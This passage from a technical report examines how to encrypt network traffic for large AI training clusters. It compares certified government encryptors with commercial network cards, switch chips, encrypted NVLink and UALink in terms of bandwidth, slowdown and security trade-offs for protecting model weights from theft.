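If the method scales, each fragment of a trillion-parameter model would be 1/24 of 16 Tb, or 667 Gb. With two sites, one fragment per step and a 2-second step, each site would have to send the other 333 Gb/s. Scaling the traffic of the 12-billion-parameter run in proportion to model size gives 170 to 420 Gb/s, which includes this estimate, though that run had more sites and probably a different step time.

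| Method, two sites | 2-second steps | KG-142 pairs | 0.2-second steps | KG-142 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, gradients summed at each site first | 12 Tb/s | 120 | 120 Tb/s | 1,200 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | 333 Gb/s | 4 | 3.3 Tb/s | 34 |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit | 83 Gb/s | 1 | 833 Gb/s | 9 |

Two encryptors in series would double each count. With eight sites in a ring, each site would send 1.75 times as much data as in the table, so 2-second steps would need six pairs of KG-142s on each of the eight links, or two pairs with 4-bit numbers. These are all ordinary purchases for a government program; four pairs of KG-142s have a list price of $1.3 million.

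Encryptor failures also matter less. With Decoupled DiLoCo, a site that loses its encryptor continues training alone and catches up later, while the other sites keep training.

Recovering from a long outage requires sending more data, because the returning site needs a fresh copy of the weights and the optimizer's two running averages. Together these are three times the size of the model, or 48 Tb at 2 bytes per value. The other sites can continue for up to 24 steps, or 48 seconds, before they have to wait for the copy to arrive. Four pairs of KG-142s would need at least two minutes to send it. Avoiding the wait would take another 1 Tb/s, or ten more pairs, which is hard to justify for something that should happen a few times a year.

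The link needs encryption as strong as that on the link carrying checkpoints, because its traffic is just as sensitive despite the lower bandwidth. All 24 fragments cross it every 48 seconds. They contain either the weights or changes to them, depending on where the merging program runs. An eavesdropper with an old copy of the model could use the changes to keep it up to date.

### Links that are slow on purpose

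Where a site limits its outgoing bandwidth to hinder theft, as in the earlier example of 500 kb/s, a slow encryptor such as the TACLANE-Nano doesn't slow the link any further. Its low speed is also a crude backstop if the limiter fails. Sending 2 TB of weights would take 2.7 minutes through a KG-142 but 44 hours through a Nano, which would give guards some chance to notice.

However, such a site can't train jointly with other sites. Even the 4-bit version of Decoupled DiLoCo sends 83 Gb/s, about 170,000 times the limit. Raising the limit to that rate would let a thief copy the weights in just over three minutes.

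A petabyte of incoming data would take two and a half years to arrive through a Nano, so a site that needs large datasets has to install a faster encryptor for them or bring them in on drives. A faster encryptor alone isn't enough if outgoing traffic is limited to 500 kb/s, because the receiver normally acknowledges every second packet. With 9,000-byte packets, that limit allows only about 740 acknowledgments a second, which holds the incoming transfer to roughly 107 Mb/s. To use a 100 Gb/s encryptor, the site would need a one-way protocol, in which the sender includes enough redundant data for the receiver to repair losses without replying.

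## Encrypting inside the cluster with commercial chips

Nvidia and Broadcom sell network cards that encrypt at 800 Gb/s, eight times the speed of the fastest encryptor with a publicly documented NSA certificate. The cards use AES-GCM, and so does MACsec, the standard that the certified Ethernet encryptors build on, so the cipher can't be the reason for the difference in speed.

### How AES-GCM reaches 800 Gb/s

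AES with a 256-bit key scrambles each 16-byte block in 14 rounds. A chip designer can give each round its own circuit and connect the circuits in a pipeline, so that 14 blocks are in progress at once. Each block still takes 14 clock cycles, but a finished one comes out every cycle. At a clock speed of 1 GHz, one pipeline handles

128 bits × 10^9 per second = 128 Gb/s

and seven pipelines side by side can handle 800 Gb/s in one direction. Because GCM encrypts a counter, the pipelines can even run ahead of the data, which leaves only an exclusive-or to do when a block arrives. That keeps the delay short as well. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) cites an "ultra-low latency" AES-GCM circuit from the company Silex Insight for PCI Express 5.0, the connection between a server's processor and its cards.

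The check value looks harder to speed up. For ciphertext blocks C_1 to C_n, and leaving out the header, the chip has to compute

Y = C_1·H^n ⊕ C_2·H^(n−1) ⊕ … ⊕ C_n·H

where H is a secret value derived from the key and the multiplication is a special kind for 128-bit blocks. The obvious method multiplies C_1 by H, adds C_2, multiplies by H again and so on, and every step waits for the last. But two circuits can split the work. One takes the odd-numbered blocks, the other takes the even-numbered ones, both multiply by H² at each step instead of H, and the chip combines their results at the end. Eight circuits can do the same with H⁸.

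Even ordinary processors are now fast enough to encrypt 100 Gb/s. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the encryption limit of a single Intel server processor core at about 13.9 GB/s, or 111 Gb/s. Two such cores, one for each direction of traffic, could match the arithmetic of a KG-142.

Moving data to the cipher and back often takes longer than encrypting it. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) compares encryption inside an experimental network card with encryption by a server's main processor, which starts only after the data has arrived in memory. The processor reached about 3,600 MB/s, or 29 Gb/s, even on gigabyte-sized transfers. The card avoids the extra trip by encrypting data as it passes through. Commercial designers therefore put encryption in chips that the traffic has to cross anyway.

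### Network cards, switches and optical modules

Nvidia advertises encryption at up to 800 Gb/s for its ConnectX-8 network card. The manual for one version of the card lists hardware support for IPsec, MACsec and Google's PSP protocol, but gives no encryption rate. It also lists Ethernet speeds only up to 400 Gb/s, so an operator may need two ports to reach 800 Gb/s over Ethernet. None of the three protocols protects native InfiniBand traffic, which the card also carries.

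Broadcom promises line-rate PSP encryption on the Thor Ultra, its 800 Gb/s card. Nvidia's BlueField-4 also has 800 Gb/s Ethernet with built-in encryption, according to ServeTheHome. These are all makers' figures, and no independent tester seems to have measured any of the cards encrypting RDMA traffic at 800 Gb/s, so a buyer should measure the encrypted throughput in a two-rack trial like the one described earlier.

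PSP is the most interesting of the three protocols for a large cluster, because Google designed it for machines with very many peers. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022), in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, explain that an IPsec card stores the keys and settings for every connection in a table. At 256 bytes in each direction, 10 million connections need about 5 GB of memory, far more than an affordable card has. PSP avoids the table by having the server's software pass the key to the card with each packet it sends. When a packet arrives, the receiving card computes the key from an index number in the packet and a master key stored on the card.

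PSP also leaves the original IP header in place, so switches can still route the packet and mark it for congestion. An inline encryptor at the accelerator's port has trouble with both tasks. Before Google had PSP cards, it encrypted nearly all its traffic in software, which took about 0.7% of the company's processing power. By 2022 the cards were saving 0.5%. These figures cover Google's general traffic and don't show how much encryption slows a training run.

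MACsec is more common in switches. Broadcom's Jericho4, a switch chip for links between data centers, has 51.2 Tb/s of capacity and encrypts on every port at line rate, according to Converge Digest. Encrypting the same traffic would take 512 KG-142s. All About Circuits reports, without citing a test, that encryption has no effect on throughput. That can't be quite right for a full link, because MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame. Chip makers are also starting to build MACsec into the signal processors of long-distance optical modules at 800 Gb/s and 1.6 Tb/s, according to Semiconductor Engineering.

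Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* describes a large drawback of using MACsec inside a cluster. Each switch decrypts the traffic when it arrives and encrypts it again for the next cable, so the operator has to trust every switch on the path. IPsec and PSP can run from one network card to another, so that the switches handle only ciphertext. The article comes from Rambus, which sells encryption designs for all these uses and so has a commercial interest in recommending several of them, but the point about MACsec follows from how the protocol works.

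### Ultra Ethernet's group keys

Ultra Ethernet is a version of Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, developed by a consortium of more than 100 companies. Its first specification, released in June 2025, includes an optional security layer called the Transport Security Subsystem (TSS). TSS encrypts traffic from one network card to another using AES-GCM with a 256-bit key, and treats the switches in between as untrusted (*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations*, 2025).

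The main novelty of TSS is how it handles keys. An operator puts all the cards working on one job into a group, and a central manager gives every member the same group key. In the mode intended for distributed jobs, each card derives a sending key from the group key and its own address. The other members can derive the same key when they need to decrypt. A card can therefore communicate with 100,000 others without setting up a security association for each one.

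The separate sending keys also stop a job from exceeding the number of packets each key can safely encrypt. TSS sets that limit between 2^27 and 2^34.5 packets, depending on the security assumptions. A card sending 4,200-byte frames at 800 Gb/s reaches the lower limit in 6 seconds and the higher one in 17 minutes. If 100,000 cards all encrypted with the group key directly, they would reach even the higher limit in about a hundredth of a second. TSS can replace the sending keys automatically as the packet count rises.

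A group key is convenient, but a thief who extracted it from a single card could derive all the sending keys and read the whole job's traffic until the manager issued a new group key. With pairwise keys, the same theft would expose only that card's own connections.

TSS also can't protect the congestion marks that switches add, because the switches don't have the key. A tampered switch could set false marks and slow the training job, though it couldn't read the gradients or change them unnoticed.

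The network card decrypts the data, and TSS doesn't protect it between the card and the accelerator's memory. The designers of TSS expect other mechanisms to do that. TSS is also optional, so a buyer can't assume that an Ultra Ethernet card includes it, and it isn't clear which cards will. Rambus offers TSS circuit designs for up to 1.6 Tb/s, but other companies have to build them into their chips. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium describes the Thor Ultra card as fully compliant with its specification but lists PSP as the card's encryption.

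### Encrypted NVLink

Nvidia's encryption for NVLink is part of a feature called confidential computing, which is meant to let a customer run a model on someone else's servers without the servers' owner being able to read it. The server's processor sets aside a protected area of memory for the customer's software. The accelerator encrypts the data it exchanges with that area and with other accelerators.

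Nvidia removed NVLink encryption from Hopper-generation servers with eight accelerators "to improve performance", then restored it in the Blackwell generation. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* lists it for servers with up to eight accelerators. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a single protected area covering all 72 accelerators of a Vera Rubin rack. Operators of the 72-accelerator GB300 racks now in wide use would need to confirm with Nvidia whether those racks have the same protection.

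The best measurements come from Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai. They ran the same jobs on the same eight-accelerator B200 server with confidential computing on and off:

| Training job | Off | On | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |
| 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |

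The paper attributes the whole slowdown to encrypted communication, since the accelerators did arithmetic as fast as they did without encryption. Encryption reduced the bandwidth for copying data between accelerators by 11–18%. The paper reports a 10% loss for all-reduce, but its measurements, 185 GB/s without encryption and 156 GB/s with it, show a 16% loss.

The 8-bit result is a poor guide to a frontier run because the setup probably wasn't well tuned. Developers use 8-bit arithmetic because it is faster than 16-bit, but in this test it was slower even with encryption off. The other two results are more useful, and show a 10–12% loss of training speed, equivalent to switching off 10,000 to 12,000 accelerators in a cluster of 100,000. That is a large loss, but a much smaller burden than filling 14 racks with KG-142s for every rack of accelerators.

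Encryption slows small messages more than large ones. A short write from one accelerator to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. For the 240 expert-parallel exchanges in the earlier example, the extra delay adds up to about 2.6 milliseconds per pass. That hardly matters in a 2-second step, but the delay would matter in a program that sends many small messages one after another.

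NVLink encryption may also prevent Nvidia's switches from adding up gradients, because the switches can't read the encrypted values. Asad and Grunseid found that a related feature, in which the switch copies one message to many accelerators, doesn't work when confidential computing is on.

Running a finished model loses less throughput. In Nvidia's own test on newer B300 accelerators, throughput fell by 1.0–7.5%, so the advertised "up to 98%" of normal performance is near the favorable end of that range. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 3% for a large model on eight accelerators when it wrote long answers, and 14% when it wrote short ones. With standard software that didn't yet include Nvidia's fixes, one accelerator lost 34–39%. The accelerator sat idle while the processor waited for an encrypted copy of each new token, which it needed before it could schedule the next step.

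### The gap between NVLink and the network

These measurements cover at most eight accelerators in one server. A training cluster also has to send gradients across the scale-out network, which is a serious problem for confidential computing on Blackwell because turning it on stops the network card from reading or writing the accelerator's memory directly. The data has to go from the accelerator to its server's processor, across the network to another server's processor, and then to that server's accelerator.

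The encrypted path between an accelerator and its processor runs at about 10 GB/s (80 Gb/s), a tenth of the network card's speed, because one processor core does all the encryption for each accelerator. Asad and Grunseid didn't time training across several servers, but the earlier example gives a rough idea of the slowdown. At that speed, sending 500 Gb of gradients per accelerator takes 6.3 seconds, which lengthens the 2-second step to 7 seconds. In another of their tests, the path from processor to accelerator ran at only 3.5 GB/s, which would lengthen the step to over 18 seconds.

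A standard called TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) solves this by letting a network card join the protected area, so that the card can again exchange data directly with the accelerator. TSS is also designed to work with TDISP. But TDISP needs support in the processor, the accelerator and the network card, and it wasn't yet available on the servers that Asad and Grunseid tested. Until it is, an operator with Blackwell accelerators can either encrypt only in the network cards, which protects the cables and switches at full speed but leaves plaintext inside the server, or use confidential computing, which also protects data inside the server but is too slow for a large training run.

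Confidential computing also turns off the accelerator's profiling tools and fine-grained timers, because an attacker could use them to infer secrets. Engineers rely on those tools to find out why a training run is slow.

### UALink

The first full specification of UALink, an open alternative to NVLink, came out in April 2025. UALink's designers originally left security to other layers and added it later. *Securing UALink* (Neustadter and van der Leest, 2026) announces a security module from Synopsys, a company that licenses chip designs. The module encrypts the links between up to 1,024 accelerators with AES-GCM. Both authors work for Synopsys, and they promise no loss of speed but give no measurement.

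This scheme makes encryption mandatory but the check value optional, which is an odd choice. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the message. An attacker with access to the cable could therefore alter gradients without knowing the key, and if the check value is off, nobody would notice unless training went visibly wrong. Operators who buy UALink hardware should keep the check value on.

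| Method | What it protects | Where plaintext reappears | Availability, December 2026 | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | One cable at a time | Every switch | Network cards and switch chips; spreading to optical modules | No independent figure |
| IPsec or PSP in network cards | Traffic from card to card | The card and its server | Cards advertised at 800 Gb/s | No figure for training |
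| Ultra Ethernet TSS | Traffic from card to card | The card and its server | Designs for chip makers | None published |
| Encrypted NVLink | Links between accelerators | The accelerators | Eight Blackwell accelerators; 72 advertised for Vera Rubin | 11–13% for 16-bit dense and mixture-of-experts training; 24% in one 8-bit test |
| UALink security module | Links between accelerators | The accelerators, and possibly switches | Design for chip makers | None published |

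### Why certified encryptors are slower

No manufacturer or agency has published a full explanation for the gap, so part of any answer is guesswork.

The best-documented reason is the time it takes to develop an encryptor and get it approved. General Dynamics' 400 Gb/s module still has no public certificate more than four years after the contract for it. The bandwidth of commercial network cards doubled from 800 Gb/s to 1.6 Tb/s per accelerator in a single Nvidia generation. An encryptor designed to match current network cards can easily be a generation behind by the time agencies are allowed to buy it.

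High-assurance encryptors are also made in small numbers. Viasat needed more than 25 years to sell 100,000 high-assurance devices of all kinds, while a single large training cluster uses 100,000 network cards. If a custom chip cost $100 million to develop, that would come to $1,000 per card over 100,000 cards but $20,000 per encryptor over 5,000 encryptors. Encryptor makers therefore have a strong reason to buy reprogrammable chips, which run at lower clock speeds but cost them nothing to design and would let them install new algorithms in a box that stays in service for ten years. This is an inference, as none of the public data sheets described here confirms which kind of chip the makers use.

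The rules on red/black separation are public, but their effect on speed isn't. Separate hardware for each side requires more chips, and every bit has to cross between them. Public descriptions of certified equipment also mention alarms that stop transmission when the cryptography fails. Some encryptors probably detect failures by running two copies of the cipher and comparing their outputs.

These design choices together would more than quadruple the number of AES pipelines, by a rough estimate. At 400 MHz, a plausible speed for a reprogrammable chip, one pipeline handles 51 Gb/s, so 800 Gb/s takes 16 pipelines. Covering both directions takes 32, and duplicating everything brings the total to 64. A custom chip at 1 GHz without duplication needs 14. The certified design would therefore be expensive and hot, but still feasible.

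The most likely explanation for the gap is that governments order a new generation of encryptors only every several years and then take a long time to approve it. The extra hardware probably matters less, since General Dynamics already offers a 400 Gb/s module.

### What a commercial chip gives up

A good commercial card protects data against cable tapping as well as a certified encryptor does. The two differ in how they behave when the chip itself is faulty or under attack.

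A certified encryptor keeps plaintext and ciphertext in separate hardware. In a ConnectX-8, the plaintext, the ciphertext and the working keys all pass through the same chip. The card also has a programmable 16-core processor, and Nvidia promotes the ability to run custom network software on it. This is useful for the network but complicates security. Seaman argued for two-port encryptors on the grounds that they run little enough code for somebody to check it all, which is hardly true of a programmable network card.

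The operator also has to trust the maker's firmware. Nvidia and Broadcom cards check the firmware's digital signature before running it. This stops anyone without the signing key from installing altered firmware, but it doesn't show that the signed version is free of bugs. It also doesn't help if a spy agency steals the key or recruits someone who can use it.

Confidential computing adds a check called attestation, in which the accelerator produces a signed report of what it is running. Nvidia's online service compares the report with a list of approved versions, so the company that makes the chip and writes its firmware also decides whether it passes. A cluster with no outside connections would need a way to run the check locally. On Blackwell servers, the Intel or AMD processor has to produce its own attestation report. Vera Rubin racks use Nvidia's processors, which also support confidential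 computing, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. Using Nvidia's processors simplifies the system but requires even more trust in Nvidia.

Physical protection is the clearest loss in moving to commercial chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that the makers of commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. A thief with a card in a laboratory can open it, probe it, or record its power use and radio signals. Certified encryptors have tamper protection and emission controls against these attacks. The government also keeps track of every KG-142, while an attacker can easily buy a dozen commercial cards and practice on them for a year.

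### Inside a guarded building

The best argument for accepting these weaknesses is that certified encryptors wouldn't remove them. The accelerators, network cards and switches on the red side of an encryptor are commercial products, and they handle plaintext however good the encryptor is. When the network cards encrypt traffic with PSP or TSS, the switches carry no plaintext, so the commercial design exposes the model in fewer places.

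The building's security makes up for much of the physical protection that commercial cards lack. An attacker would have to get a card past the guards to examine it in a lab, and shielding around the room can contain radio signals that the card leaks. Government rules allow unencrypted classified traffic in an approved space, so commercial encryption there adds to security that officials already accept.

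Google takes a similar approach in its ordinary data centers. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists PSP among encryption software at FIPS 140-3 Level 1, the lowest of the four levels, and describes physical data center security as another layer of defense. But Google designed that system to protect many customers' data at a reasonable cost, so its use there doesn't show whether the approach would withstand a state attack on a single model.

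The argument against commercial chips is that guards can't see a flaw in a chip. A bad firmware update or a tampered delivery arrives through normal channels with the right paperwork. The cluster's 100,000 cards are identical, so they would all share the flaw. The attackers that Thiergart and colleagues consider could assign 1,000 experts to finding it, and with TSS they might need the group key from only one card.

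This is a good reason not to rely on the cards alone, but a weaker reason to install certified encryptors in the hall. A compromised card can already read the plaintext of its own server, but it can't send 2 terabytes of weights out of the building if the only outside links pass through a certified encryptor and a strict rate limit. If those links rely on the same model of commercial card, the flaw that exposed the weights could also let an attacker send them out.

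A government with cleared staff and an accredited hall can therefore reasonably use commercial encryption between its racks. The decision is harder for a private company. It has more reason to encrypt inside the hall, because it can't vet its staff as thoroughly, but it also depends more on the chips being sound. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short of the SL5 draft. They advise companies to approach chip makers early in the design of new chips, because security features take years to develop.

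### Certifying part of a chip

A possible compromise is to build a small encryption block into a network card or switch and certify only that block. The rest of the chip could then change with every product generation.

Under the civilian FIPS rules, a laboratory can evaluate an encryption block as a product in its own right. Google (2024) published a FIPS security policy for its Inline Crypto Engine, a hardware module that handles AES-GCM for both IPsec and PSP. Synopsys also designed its UALink module to support FIPS certification. Such blocks might still fail the NSA's broader tests, and it is unclear whether the NSA has a program to certify them for network chips.

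Such a block would have to be the last thing the data passes through before the port, with no way around it. Otherwise a compromised processor elsewhere on the chip could send plaintext out by another route. The block would need its own storage for keys, and probably its own power supply, because shared power lines can carry traces of the plaintext. Each time the maker moved the block to a new manufacturing process, its electrical behavior would change and someone would have to retest its emissions.

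Rambus expects customers to use its TSS circuits in chiplets, which are small separate chips that share a package. A chiplet could make certification easier, since it puts the encryption on its own piece of silicon, which a maker could reuse in several products.

Accounting for the cards could still be a nuisance. If every card with a certified block became a Controlled Cryptographic Item, a cluster's operator would have to track 100,000 of them, and technicians couldn't throw broken ones away. Until certified blocks exist, a government operator that needs approved encryption at these speeds can consider layering two independent commercial products under the NSA's existing program.

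Optical modules may be the more practical place to start. A module is a separate part that plugs into a switch, so it already has a physical boundary. Plaintext would enter as an electrical signal, and ciphertext would leave as light through a glass fiber, which can't conduct stray electrical signals. Commercial makers are already putting MACsec into modules for long-distance links, the links that most need certified encryption. With certified 800 Gb/s modules, the 12 Tb/s link for synchronous training between two sites would need 15 pairs, which would plug into switch ports that the operator has to fill anyway.
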